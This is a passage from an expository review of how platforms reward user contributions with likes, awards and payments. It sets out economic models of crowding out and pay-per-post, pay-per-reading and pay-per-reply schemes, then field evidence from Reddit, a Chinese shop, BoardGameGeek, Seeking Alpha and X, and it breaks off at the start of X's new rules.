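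A newer experiment on Reddit found no such increase. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 posts and comments between April 2025 and January 2026. They bought one-dollar awards for most of the users and left the rest as a comparison group. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from an obvious bot. The message with the award praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said the user had won a lottery.

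None of the eight combinations made people write more over the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery wrote slightly less, but Oda and colleagues didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, so this could be chance. Many recipients wrote back to thank the giver, more often when the giver seemed human. In the basic game, people reply to a reward only if they gain from it, so these thanks are slight evidence that the game underestimates how willing people are to reply.

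The two Reddit experiments had different results, but it is hard to say why because the experiments differed in so many ways. Burtch and colleagues' awards were anonymous and went to people who had written stories. Oda and colleagues' awards came with a message, which some recipients may have taken as an invitation to chat, and went to people on general forums about advice and knowledge. Each of the nine groups had only about 270 people, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Reddit had also abolished its old awards in 2023 and later introduced new ones that were more openly commercial. Even in 2019, when Reddit first added dozens of awards, one user quoted by Trujillo complained that they "just kinda blend together". Awards may lose their value when there are too many of them, or when they look like a way for the site to make money.

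### When approval brings an audience

Likes please the person who gets them, and on most platforms they also lead the site's software to show the post to more people, so approval attracts more approval. Wachs and colleagues cite an experiment on a social news site in which one random upvote raised a post's final rating by 25%, because later voters followed earlier ones. In the meta-rewards game, each user decides separately whether to reward a post, so a chance early reward can't attract more rewards in this way.

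Ranking also limits what a platform can learn from these experiments about rewarding everyone. If Twitter multiplied every user's scores by 16, the order of the tweets would stay the same and nobody would gain attention. Mummalaneni and colleagues boosted only about 0.8% of active users, who took attention from the other 99.2%. Similarly, some of the extra answers to upvoted questions on Stack Overflow may have come from people who would otherwise have answered a different question. The pleasure of receiving a vote doesn't depend on rank, so that part of the effect could extend to more people, though a vote would mean less if everybody got one.

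A platform therefore has to decide how to divide limited attention. If the first few likes matter most, spreading attention widely should produce more posts than concentrating it on a few stars. In Srinivasan's model, readers dislike bad posts, but the platform can still gain by showing some of them, because people whose bad posts get a little attention keep posting, and some of their later posts are good. If the platform also valued people's enjoyment of being read, it would show even more bad posts.

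*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a site that maximizes advertising revenue hides the least able creators altogether, shows average creators' work only to people interested in the subject, and spreads the best creators' work far beyond their natural audience.

The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what determines a post's quality. In Srinivasan's model, quality is random, so someone who has just written a bad post is as likely as anyone else to write a good one next time. In the model of Chen, Li and Preuss, some creators are more able than others, so encouraging the least able mostly brings in more weak posts. A platform could test which assumption better fits its users by checking how well the reception of a person's earlier posts predicts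 the reception of their next one.

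## What the models predict when a platform pays its users

Some platforms pay people to post, as YouTube and TikTok do with their more popular creators. In the linear public-goods game, as the four-player example showed, payment works once it exceeds what people would otherwise lose by posting. *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) finds the same threshold in an evolutionary model in which an institution adjusts its rewards as people's behaviour changes. Full cooperation in that model requires the minimum reward, after scaling, to exceed c − rc/N, where c is the cost of contributing, r is the multiplier and N is the group size. With the numbers from the example, this is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6.

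People who already enjoy posting need a smaller payment. The Wikipedia author in the earlier example, whose enjoyment fell 0.1 short of the effort, would write the article for a payment just above 0.1. But a platform can't easily tell which users would post without being paid. Suppose that 30 of 100 users post for free, another 10 would post for slightly more than 0.1, and the other 60 would need more than 1. A payment of 0.2 per post gets the 10 to post, but the platform pays all 40 posters, for a total of 8, or 0.8 for each extra post.

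This prediction assumes that payment leaves people's other reasons for posting unchanged and that paid posts are as good as unpaid ones, but either assumption can be wrong.

### How payment can hide generosity

Someone who writes helpful posts for free looks generous, but if the site pays for posts, the same person might just want the money. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modeled this problem to explain why incentives sometimes backfire. They cite a study in which schoolchildren collected less money for charity when they were paid according to how much they raised. Crowding out is a fall in unpaid motivation caused by an offer of payment.

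In the model, people differ in how much they value contributing and how much they value money. Others can see only how much a person contributes, and have to guess why. People want others to think they are generous. If each further post takes more effort than the last, a person's number of posts can be written as

posts = value of contributing + (payment × value of money) + (concern for image × credit per post)

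The credit per post is how much one more post raises other people's estimate of the poster's generosity. When generosity and love of money vary equally and independently across people,

credit per post = 1 / (1 + payment²)

Without payment, the credit for an extra post is 1, because only generosity can explain why one person posts more than another. With a payment of 1, love of money explains as much of the difference as generosity does, so the credit falls to a half. With a payment of 2, love of money explains four times as much as generosity, and the credit falls to a fifth.

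Suppose the average person values contributing at 4 and money at 1, and has a concern for image of 6:

| Payment per post | From valuing contributing | From money | From image | Average number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Any payment between about 0.17 and 5.83 leads to fewer posts than no payment. Larger payments increase posting because the money outweighs the lost credit.

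Payment also changes who posts. A payment of 2 weakens the image motive by 4.8, so people who value money at less than 2.4 post less and people who value it at more than 2.4 post more. Bénabou and Tirole cite a similar finding from 1973, that paying for blood brought in new donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free.

In the example, very small payments still help slightly, but they can reduce contributions if people also dislike looking greedy. With a concern about greed of 2, a payment of just 0.1 lowers the average from 10 to 9.8. If contributing takes time that people could have spent earning money, it starts to look greedy only when the payment exceeds the value of that time. A few dollars for an hour's work on an article may therefore damage the author's image less than a few dollars for a tweet.

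The best evidence that Bénabou and Tirole offer for their model comes from an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme:

| | No payment | About $7 | About $7, which donors could give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who joined | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men who joined | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The model predicts this pattern if women care more than men about seeming compassionate. Greater generosity alone would explain why more women joined without payment, but not why payment put them off. Still, the experiment averaged only about 40 people per cell of the table, and nobody measured their concern for image. The model can accommodate the difference between men and women, but it did not predict it in advance.

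The charity option suggests a site could avoid crowding out by letting users give their payments away. Bénabou and Tirole warn that this may not always work, because someone who turns down money can seem to be trying to impress people. Public recognition has the same weakness, because if people differ in how much they care about their image, making contributions more visible leads others to suspect that contributors are seeking attention. Once visibility is high, making contributions eight times as visible only doubles the average image motive.

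Social pressure can also strengthen or weaken the effect of a payment. If only a few people are very selfish, others contribute to avoid resembling them, and each person who joins because of the payment makes it more embarrassing not to contribute. The payment has less effect if only a few people are exceptionally generous, because each newcomer makes contributing less of a distinction. Writing for Wikipedia is probably closer to the second case, since hardly anyone thinks less of people who don't do it.

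For the model to apply to a platform, users must care what readers infer about them from their posts, and readers must know that the site pays. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same mathematics describes people who judge their own motives by what they have done. The model may therefore also apply to anonymous users, but this wider scope makes it harder to test.

### Paying for posts, readings or replies

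In the model above, people choose how much to contribute but not the quality of their contributions. Usui, Toriumi and Sugawara, in *User behaviors in consumer-generated media under monetary reward schemes*, added quality and monetary rewards to the game of posts, comments and replies. Their example is Rakuten Recipe, a Japanese site that gives people shopping points for posting recipes.

Some of their simulated users, the contributors, can post, comment and reply. The others only read and comment. Each contributor has three numbers that change as the simulation runs:

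- a posting rate, B;
- a comment rate, L, which also determines how often they reply to comments;
- a quality level, Q, from 1/8 to 1.

Good posts take longer to write, so a contributor who gets a chance to post does so with probability B × (1/8) / Q. A contributor who always writes at the lowest quality can post at every chance, while one who always writes at the highest quality can post at most one time in eight.

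Each of the contributor's contacts then reads the post with probability Q divided by the number of posts available to that reader. A reader comments with probability L × Q, using the reader's own L, and the poster replies with probability L × Q, using the poster's L. In units of the effort that goes into a top-quality post, the payoffs are:

| Action | Cost to the giver | Value to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
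| Post | Q | 8Q (to each reader) |
| Comment | 0.5Q | 4Q (to the poster) |
| Reply | 0.25Q | 2Q (to the commenter) |

A user's overall payoff is

M × money + (1 − M) × psychological rewards − costs

where M is the user's preference for money. Usui and colleagues set M at random at the start of each run and never change it. They call contributors with M of at least 0.5 money-preferring, and set M to 0 for users who only read and comment.

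The site pays an amount π (pi) under one of three schemes: each time a contributor posts (S1), each time someone reads the post (S2), or each time the poster replies to a comment (S3). Users then copy and recombine the strategies of more successful users of the same type, with occasional random changes. Usui and colleagues tested payments from 0 to 10, running each setting 100 times for 1,000 generations.

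Their first network had 80 users in three communities. Two users from the same community had a 50% chance of being linked, and two from different communities had a 5% chance. The results were:

| | Payment per post | Payment per reading | Payment per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Fell quickly | Stayed about the same or fell slightly | Rose |
| Comment rate | Lowest | Slightly higher | Highest |
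| Contributors' average payoff | Below the unpaid level unless π was about 6 or more | Rose with π | Rose with π |
| Payoff of users who only read and comment | Fell | Hardly changed | Slightly higher than with payment per reading |

Payment per post produced the most posts, but everyone's payoff dropped sharply as the payment π rose from 0 to 1, then recovered slowly as it rose further. Contributors who preferred psychological rewards were worse off at every payment level than with no payment. Only contributors who preferred money ended up better off than with no payment, and only when the payment was large.

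Paying contributors for each reply raised the quality of posts and the number of comments even when the payment, π, was small, and raising π above 2 added little. Payment didn't increase the number of posts, because contributors spent more time on each one. Contributors who preferred psychological rewards nearly always earned higher payoffs than those who preferred money, even though the scheme pays in money.

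The second network, with 4,039 users, came from real Facebook data. The results were similar but mostly more pronounced. Paying users per reply again raised quality and commenting the most, even when π was small. The main exception was that paying 0.8 or less per post had no visible effect on behaviour.

Usui and colleagues also divided the change in users' average payoff by the money the site paid out per contributor. The result was always negative for payment per post, and positive for payment per reply, especially when π was small. Because the payments themselves count towards users' payoffs, a scheme that changed nobody's behaviour would also give a positive result, which makes the figures for payment per reply less impressive. The negative result for payment per post means that the changes in behaviour lowered users' payoffs by more than the payments raised them.

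### Why the schemes rank as they do

Most of this ranking follows from the formulas, without a simulation. Suppose one contributor changes the quality, Q, of their posts while everybody else stays the same. Their chance of posting is proportional to 1/Q. Under payment per post, expected earnings depend only on that chance, so they are also proportional to 1/Q.

When the platform pays per reading, each post gets readers in proportion to its quality, Q. This cancels the 1/Q, so expected earnings don't depend on quality.

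A reply requires someone to read the post, someone to comment on it and the poster to respond. The probability of each step is proportional to Q, so the product of the three is proportional to Q³. Multiplying that product by 1/Q gives earnings proportional to Q².

For example, take a contributor with ten contacts, each of whom has five posts to choose from. Suppose B and everyone's L are 1, and π is 1. Expected earnings for each chance to post are:

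| Quality | Chance of posting | Payment per post | Payment per reading | Payment per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A user who switches from the lowest quality to the highest earns an eighth as much under payment per post, but 64 times as much under payment per reply. The expected effort of writing is the same in every row, because eight of the worst posts take as much effort as one of the best.

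Comments already give people a reason to write well, so payment per post lowers quality only if it outweighs that reason. In this example, a contributor with M = 0.75 does better with the worst possible posts once π is above about 0.28. For a contributor with M = 0.25, the threshold is about 3.1. Medium quality is never the best choice for either.

But these figures assume that nobody else changes, and when some contributors lower their quality, others have more reason to do the same. If all other contributors drop to the lowest quality, they post eight times as often, and each reader has 33 posts to choose from instead of five. Any one post then attracts far fewer readers and comments, and the contributor who would have lowered their quality at a payment of 3.1 now does so at about 0.5. This is probably why everyone's payoff fell so quickly in the simulation as the payment rose from 0 to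 1.

Payment per reply also fixes the weakest part of the unpaid game by giving posters a reason to reply. If a top-quality post costs 1, replying to a comment on it costs 0.25 and earns M × π. These earnings cover the cost once π reaches 1/3 if M is 0.75, 1 if M is 0.25, and 2 if M is 0.125. At a π of 2, nearly all contributors gain by replying, which may explain why larger payments added little. Readers then comment in response, because a comment is worth writing if the poster replies to more than a quarter of comments.

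As in some of the earlier models, L controls both commenting and replying, so paying for replies also leads contributors to comment on other people's posts. Real users could instead take the money for their replies and ignore everyone else's posts.

Payment per post will encourage junk in any model where people can trade quality for quantity and the site pays the same for every post. The neutral effect of payment per reading, however, depends on the particular formulas used here. If readers flocked to the best posts, so that readership rose with Q², payment per reading would reward quality. If a misleading headline attracted as many readers as a good article, payment per reading would reward junk, just as payment per post does.

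The advantage of payment per reply is the most doubtful prediction, because people in the model can write bad posts but not bad replies. A real site that paid for replies would attract users who answered every comment with "thanks", and pairs of friends who commented on each other's posts to collect the money. If paid posters replied to every comment, their earnings would be proportional to Q instead of Q², so the payment would still favour quality, but much less strongly.

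The model does not include the crowding out that Bénabou and Tirole describe. Each user's M is fixed, and a comment on a top-quality post is worth 4 to its author, before weighting by 1 − M, whether or not the site pays. Psychological rewards collapse under payment per post, but only because bad posts attract fewer comments. If payment also made people look greedy, all three schemes would do worse than in the simulations, and payment per reply might lose its advantage at small payments.

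Usui and colleagues had data on who was linked to whom on Facebook, but none on how people behave when a site pays them. They leave a comparison with real posting data to future work. Their simulated users also can't leave, so the simulated site keeps its readers even if it fills up with junk.

### Users with few friends and users with many

Usui's simulated users copy successful strategies from anywhere in the network, so a user with three friends may imitate one with a hundred. Ueki, Toriumi and Sugawara (2023), in *User's Position-Dependent Strategies in Consumer-Generated Media with Monetary Rewards*, let users learn what works in their own position. They made ten copies of a network of 400 users, and each user tries different strategies in different copies and learns from the ones that did best. They also dropped the separate group of users who never post, since users who don't benefit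 from posting can learn not to post.

When the site paid nothing, well-connected users who preferred psychological rewards posted more often and wrote better posts, because they could expect more comments. Users who preferred money and had few friends posted less often and wrote worse posts. These differences had not shown up under ordinary imitation, which gave all users of a type nearly the same strategy.

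Payment per post again lowered quality. Once π reached 4, users who preferred money posted at every opportunity and at the lowest possible quality. Users who preferred psychological rewards also posted lower-quality content, though the decline was slightly smaller for those with many friends.

The earlier calculation helps to explain this resistance. The payment for a post is the same however many contacts the poster has, but the comments that reward good writing increase with the number of contacts. In the example with ten contacts, the contributor with M = 0.25 switched to junk at a payment of about 3.1. With two contacts, the same person would switch at about 0.6. Paying per post would therefore do the most damage among newcomers and others with small audiences.

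Payment per reading changed little, except that money-preferring users posted slightly more. Payment per reply improved quality for all groups and left the actual rate of posting about the same. It most affected the comment rate of well-connected, money-preferring users, who get the most comments and so have the most chances to earn by replying.

Ueki and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that a comment is worth the same whatever the quality of the post. This weakens the incentive to write well without pay, because better posts still get more comments but no longer get more valuable ones. Payment per reply still did best, so the result doesn't depend on that part of the original model. But the formulas for reading, commenting and replying stayed the same, so payment per reply still rewards quality in proportion to Q². The agreement between the two papers is therefore weak evidence that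 the ranking would hold on a real site.

They also conclude that payments don't need to be high. As the site paid out more, each unit of money bought less additional activity. But they put no limit on the site's budget, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Payment and competition for readers

Payment can reduce contributions even if nobody minds looking greedy. *Does Money Talk?* (Liu and Feng, 2021) models four types of people, who differ in whether they would contribute without payment and in how well they attract an audience. It distinguishes "motivation crowding out", which is close to Bénabou and Tirole's effect, from "competition crowding out". With competition crowding out, payment draws in or encourages rivals, and people who are bad at attracting readers give up.

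As an invented example of the second effect, suppose a site has 120 readers and eight hobbyists, who each want at least ten readers and don't care about money. They get 15 readers each. When the site starts to pay, two professionals join, and each attracts four times as many readers as a hobbyist. If everyone stayed, the hobbyists would get only 7.5 readers each, so some leave. Once four have left, the remaining four get ten readers each and the professionals get 40 each. The site now has six people posting instead of eight.

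Liu and Feng find that the number of contributors and the amount of content can each rise or fall as payment increases. An earlier conference paper on the same model, *Can Monetary Incentives Increase UGC Contribution?* (2015), reports that a small payment can raise or lower the total amount of content, but a large enough payment always raises it. Payment doesn't always improve quality. These results could explain why studies of different platforms disagree about the effect of payment. However, a model that allows both outcomes is hard to refute unless researchers can first measure how many people of each type a platform has.

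Losing the hobbyists may not matter to readers if the professionals write better posts. It matters more if the hobbyists covered subjects that nobody else did, or if some of them would have improved.

Theorists also disagree about payment per post. *An economic analysis of different types of subsidies by UGC platforms* presents a model in which paying for either quantity or attention can lead users to provide more and better content. When payments are small, paying for attention works better than paying the same amount for quantity. The paper also recommends limiting how much content viewers can see, to stop people from posting more at the expense of quality. Quality therefore does not always collapse as it does under Usui and colleagues' first scheme, and a site may be able to prevent the collapse by limiting how many posts can reach an audience.

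Chen and colleagues extend their model of an advertising-funded platform so that it can pay creators as well as give them extra attention. They find that giving extra attention can still be profitable when the platform can also pay. Under mild conditions, the platform should reserve money for the most able creators. This is the opposite of a flat payment per post, and it fits the finding that people with small audiences are the most likely to respond to flat payments by posting junk. However, this policy maximises the platform's profit, and can differ from what is best for readers or creators.

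### When one person's work improves another's

In the models so far, one contributor's effort doesn't improve another's posts. But people borrow from each other, and AI tools can make this easier by drawing on existing posts to help write new ones. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) study how a platform should reward creators when their work can improve other people's. The reward in their model is attention, but the incentives would be similar if the platform paid money and creators valued it in the same way.

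Competition can discourage effort here, because a creator's effort also improves rivals' posts. Ohayon and colleagues prove that the game can have no equilibrium in which each creator chooses a fixed level of effort under two common ways of dividing attention: giving it all to the best post, or sharing it in proportion to quality.

Their alternative is to assign each creator a maximum share of attention and give them that share multiplied by the quality of their work. If a creator's work is poor, the unused attention goes to filler material instead of to rivals. This scheme always has an equilibrium that is at least as good as any other for every creator and has the highest total quality of any equilibrium.

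Suppose two creators can each work or not, and working costs 0.3. A creator's work has a quality of 0.4 if the other does nothing and 0.8 if the other also works. With a maximum share of 0.5 each, a creator who works alone gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than the cost. If both work, each gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the cost. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to work and also for neither to work, as on the busy and empty platforms described earlier.

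The reward a creator needs therefore depends on what other people do. A creator working alone needs a maximum share of 0.75 to make up for the effort. If both creators work, each needs only 0.375, so the attention that would motivate one creator alone can motivate two together. In the simple prediction at the start of this section, by contrast, each person needs the same payment however many others contribute.

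Finding the best set of shares is computationally very hard in general. But Ohayon and colleagues show that in large random networks, it is nearly optimal to reward as many people as possible, starting with those for whom effort is least burdensome.

These results require that other people's effort never reduces what a creator gains from working harder. This is plausible for a programmer who builds on other people's code, but it fails when several people answer the same question, since one good answer makes the next less useful. The platform must also be able to measure quality. If it uses clicks or reading time instead, creators will work to increase those, and the scheme will have much the same weakness as payment per reading.

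## What happened when platforms paid their users

In the models, the effect of a payment depends mostly on what users have to do to earn it. Paying per post encourages junk, paying each time a post is read has little effect on quality, and paying posters to answer comments improves it. There is evidence from working sites on the first two schemes, but none of the platforms below used the third, which did best in the simulations.

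Most of these platforms also limited how often one person could earn money, or checked posts before paying. These rules, which the models leave out, may explain why paid posts were often no worse than unpaid ones.

### Paying for a review

Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *What Are Social Incentives Worth?*, tested payment for reviews on 2,000 customers who had bought something from a Chinese online children's clothing shop in the previous 24 hours. The researchers randomly divided the customers into five groups of 400 and texted four of the groups. One message only asked for a review. The others also offered ¥10 (about $1.50), gave the number of reviews other customers had written in the past month, or did both. A week later, they collected the reviews, and two assistants rated how helpful each one was.

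| Message | Customers who wrote a review | Average length (Chinese characters) | Helpfulness (1 to 7) | Total characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 11.4 | 2.7 | 182 |
| Plain request | 6.8% | 10.4 | 2.4 | 281 |
| Request and ¥10 | 18.3% | 9.8 | 2.4 | 715 |
| Request and others' reviews | 10.3% | 16.7 | 3.3 | 686 |
| Request, ¥10 and others' reviews | 17.5% | 16.9 | 3.4 | 1,180 |

Offering customers money brought in more reviews, and telling them about other customers' reviews led them to write longer and more helpful ones. A message that did both produced the most text overall.

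The linear public-goods game predicts that payment will increase contributions, and that a payment large enough to persuade one person will persuade everybody. Here, 82% of customers did not take up an offer of ¥10 for writing about as much as a short English sentence, though some of them probably never read the message. Burtch and colleagues also offered ¥5 and found no significant difference from ¥10. If people weighed the money against the effort, doubling the offer should have persuaded everyone who valued the effort at between ¥5 and ¥10. Perhaps few customers were in that range, or perhaps the offer worked mainly by getting their attention.

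As the models predict, some of the money went to people who would have written reviews anyway. The shop paid for 73 reviews in the group that got only the offer of money, while the plain request had produced 27 without payment. Each of the 46 extra reviews therefore cost about ¥16.

Burtch and colleagues think that money weakened the social motive, because telling customers how many other people had written reviews, on top of offering them ¥10, didn't get more of them to write. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare each message with no message, but every message included a request for a review, so adding the separate effects of the two incentives counts the request twice. Compared with the plain request, the combined effect of the two incentives on the review rate was 4.3 percentage points smaller than the sum of their separate effects. With 400 people per group, a gap of that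 size could easily be chance (p is about 0.2).

The effect on length is much more convincing. Almost the same number of people wrote reviews in the two groups that were offered money, but those who also heard about other customers wrote 7 more characters on average, a difference far too large to be chance. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people who learn that reviewing is normal also feel they should do it well.

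The experiment doesn't settle whether payment encouraged junk. Paid reviews were slightly shorter than those that followed a plain request, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3 characters fewer to 2 more. In the models, payment leads to junk mainly because people write many bad posts instead of a few good ones. The experiment couldn't test this because each customer could earn the ¥10 only once.

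Other studies of paid reviews disagree about quality. *Monetary Incentive and Stock Opinions on Social Media* (Chen, Hu and Huang, 2019) summarizes research showing that payment increases the number of customer reviews, but some studies find that it lowers their quality and others find no effect. Burtch and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Ghose and Ipeirotis on Mechanical Turk, in which paid and unpaid reviews were about equally good. Reviews got better when the researchers offered a bonus for quality, and also when they told reviewers that readers would know about the payment. The second result does not fit well with the idea that visible payment spoils people's motives. But these reviewers had come to the site to work for money, so they had little reputation for generosity to lose.

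### A payment that reduced the number of reviews

Public payment, by contrast, reduced the total number of product reviews in a community where members could add each other as friends. Sun, Dong and McIntyre (2017), in *Motivation of User-Generated Content*, found that after the site began offering members small sums for reviews, those with few friends wrote 1,400% more, while those with many friends wrote 90% less.

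An increase of 1,400% means that members with few friends wrote 15 times as many reviews as before. If the two groups cover the whole membership, the total could fall only if those members had written less than about 6% of the reviews before the change. For example, if they had written 50 out of 1,000, they would then write 750, and the others would go from 950 to 95, for a total of 845. The site would lose only about 15% of its reviews, but the share written by members with few friends would rise from 5% to nearly 90%.

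In the linear game, a payment never makes posting less attractive, so the game can't produce this result. Usui and colleagues' simulations can't produce it either, since they fix each user's preference for money, and payment per post produced the most posts. Bénabou and Tirole's model can, because people with many friends have an audience that may think less of them for taking money, while people with few friends have little credit to lose. The payments were also token amounts, which may not have made up for the lost credit.

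Competition for readers is another possible explanation, since the many new reviews could have made those by established members harder to find. But people with many friends should be least affected, if their friends read their reviews anyway.

This was a change on a working site, not a randomised experiment, and members with many friends probably differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, they may have been members for longer and been closer to losing interest. Sun and colleagues report that they ruled out several alternative explanations. Their figures are the best field evidence here for crowding out, but they only count reviews, so they can't show whether readers were worse off. A hundred careful reviews may be more useful than seven hundred hasty ones, or the newcomers may have covered products that nobody had reviewed.

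The same kind of payment worked at the Chinese shop, perhaps because the shop offered it privately to customers who mostly didn't know each other. A site could test this by telling a random half of its members' friends about the payment and not telling the rest.

### Paying silent people to comment

One experiment tried to get free riders to speak by paying them. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private communities. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers published posts on 20 political issues in each community, and members could comment.

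In two communities, members got $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40 in total. In two others, members got reminders to stay civil, and Reddit's built-in filters were on. The last two communities had no payments, reminders or filters.

Across all six, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments and 189 people wrote nothing, though some of those 189 had dropped out of the study. Payment made participation significantly more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and 1 if one person writes everything. Oswald and colleagues call the effect limited, given how much they offered. The civility reminders had no detectable effect on equality. Neither payment nor reminders made the comments less toxic, but there was little toxicity to reduce.

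This payment should make the distribution of comments across users more equal even if it has no special effect on silent people. Only the first comment each day earned $2, so the scheme gave occasional commenters a reason to write without giving heavy commenters a reason to write more. It also removed the incentive in Usui and colleagues' model to split effort into many worthless posts. A site that wants more people to post, rather than more posts, could copy this daily limit.

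The surveys suggest why $2 wasn't enough for everybody. People who never commented were more likely to find the discussions toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. Some participants said they "could not add anything" or felt intimidated by how sophisticated the others were. Someone who expects insults, or who has nothing to say, may need to be paid far more than a few minutes' typing is worth. Paying people who have nothing to say wouldn't help readers much.

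Among people who did comment, those who found the discussions more toxic wrote more. A community can therefore fill up with people who don't mind conflict, and paying everyone doesn't change that.

Each condition had only two communities, which is very few because members of a community influence each other. One lively argument can change the figures for a whole group, and Oswald and colleagues note that similar communities can quickly develop in different directions. They also recruited people who were interested in politics and had agreed to take part in a study, so ordinary lurkers may be harder to persuade to post.

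### Money from the site and money from other users

On BoardGameGeek, a site for board game fans, researchers can compare payments by the platform with payments by other users. Members can spend the site's currency, GeekGold, on profile decorations or on games that other members sell. The site pays 1 to 5 GeekGold for a review and for some new discussion threads. Members can tip each other for any post, including replies, and can also give likes, which are free. The site awards badges for milestones, such as 5 or 50 reviews.

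Paridar, Ameri and Honka (2023), in *More, Faster, and Better?*, followed 16,801 active members over ten years. They estimated how much people posted on a given day, depending on the rewards they had received in the three days before:

| Reward | New threads | Reviews | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips from other users | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Likes from other users | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
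| Payment from the site | −0.02 | −0.05 | Not offered |
| Badges from the site | −0.13 | −0.09 | Not offered |

The numbers are elasticities, so 0.28 means that 10% more likes go with about 2.8% more replies.

Tips and likes are about equally effective for threads and reviews, but likes are more effective for replies, where one like has about the same effect as a tip of 1.5 GeekGold. Paridar and colleagues conclude that visible acknowledgement encourages people more than the money does. This fits the weight that the meta-rewards game puts on comments and likes. It also suggests that Usui and colleagues were right to give users psychological rewards that can outweigh money, at least when the money is a currency for buying profile decorations, though real money might have a stronger effect.

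The most active tenth of members responded less to tips than other members did. After receiving tips, these active members posted more replies, but not significantly more threads or reviews. After receiving likes, they posted more of all three.

The negative figures for the site's own payments could reflect when the payments arrive rather than a discouraging effect of being paid. The site pays for a review within about a day of its submission, so the three days after a payment are also the three days after finishing a review, when many people take a break. Paridar and colleagues give this explanation for badges, and it works just as well for payments. More importantly, members knew that any review would earn GeekGold, and in the models this expectation gives them a reason to write. The site offered GeekGold throughout the ten years, so the data contain no unpaid reviews for comparison, and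 we can't tell from them whether people would have written fewer reviews without it.

The study has no random assignment, so it adjusts for each member's overall activity on each day and for the post that earned a reward. These adjustments account for keen members posting more and also getting more likes. They don't rule out other causes, such as a lively conversation that brings a member likes for earlier replies and also gives them something to reply to. That could explain why the figures for replies are the largest.

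Paridar and colleagues also report that tips and likes led to longer, more complex, more informative and more polite posts, and that the site's rewards mostly had the opposite effect. These results are hard to trust because the estimates for complexity, informativeness and politeness are in almost the same ratio for nearly every reward. For likes and replies they are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40, and for badges and threads they are −0.17, −0.11 and −0.19. Separate qualities of a text are unlikely to move together so closely. The estimates include every day for every member, and on most days most members wrote nothing. Although the model adjusts for whether someone posted, the results may still partly reflect how much people wrote rather than how well.

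### Paying for page views

From January 2011, authors on Seeking Alpha, a site where amateur investors publish articles about stocks, could earn $10 for every 1,000 page views on an article if they published it nowhere else. They could also continue publishing without payment or exclusivity.

Chen, Hu and Huang compared 141 authors who published only paid articles after the change with 241 who published only unpaid ones, over the two years before and the two years after. All had already been writing for the site. The paid authors increased their output by 68.8% relative to the others, or about 15 extra articles each over two years.

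Authors chose whether to join, and those who planned to write more had more to gain by joining. When Chen and colleagues compared only authors with similar records, the increase was 43.2%. Matching authors by record can't remove differences in their plans, so the true effect may be smaller still. Payment also required authors to give Seeking Alpha exclusive rights, so they might otherwise have published some of the extra articles on other sites. And if paid articles drew readers away from unpaid authors, who then wrote less, the comparison would exaggerate how much payment increased the total number of articles.

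Even on the larger estimate, most of the money went to articles the site would have got anyway. If 15 extra articles were a 68.8% increase, the author would have written about 22 without payment. If all the articles attracted the same number of readers, the site paid for 37 articles to get 15 more, so each extra article cost about two and a half times what the site paid for its page views. On the 43.2% estimate, each cost 3.3 times that payment.

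Researchers can check whether a stock tip was right. Chen and colleagues counted an article as optimistic if it contained fewer negative words than most, and as pessimistic if it contained more. They then checked whether the stock did better or worse than a benchmark over the next three months. Payment made no significant difference to accuracy. Articles didn't get shorter, and authors covered more companies and industries. Paid authors' articles attracted 28.6% more comments.

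These results agree with the prediction that paying authors per reading leaves quality roughly unchanged, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Editors reviewed every article before it appeared on the site, so authors couldn't get paid for obvious junk. Stock prices are also hard to predict no matter how much work an author does, so accuracy may be a poor measure of effort. The extra comments could mean that the articles were more interesting, or only that authors chose more popular or controversial stocks.

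Output rose more than one would expect from the simulations, in which payment per reading hardly changed how much most users posted. But Seeking Alpha's authors were already interested in money, and the scheme attracted more people like them. Of the 1,045 authors who joined in the following two years and published only one type of article, 727 chose payment.

### When X paid for copied posts

X, formerly Twitter, paid users by views without having editors check each post first, and many people earned money from posts they had copied. The company replaced the scheme in September 2026. The case shows that people can earn rewards by copying, which the models leave out, although a company's change of rules isn't a controlled test.

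Under X's old rules, set out in *Creator Revenue Sharing*, people's earnings depended on how many users saw their posts, with weight on views by verified users. Mercante (2026) reports in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the scheme started in July 2023 and paid people even if they recycled other people's posts, collected news from elsewhere or deliberately made readers angry.

X first tried to repair the scheme by testing tools to find a post's original author and give them part of the money (MediaPost, *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*). Allegra Jacchia, who heads X's creator products, later said that the incentives had become misaligned and that starting again was better than adding more rules and exceptions (Сизов, 2026, *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент*, "X replaces its old revenue-sharing programme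 with rewards for original content"). Сизов adds that popular accounts had complained about earlier changes, some of which Elon Musk reversed.

X's *Original Content Rewards Program* gives the new rules:

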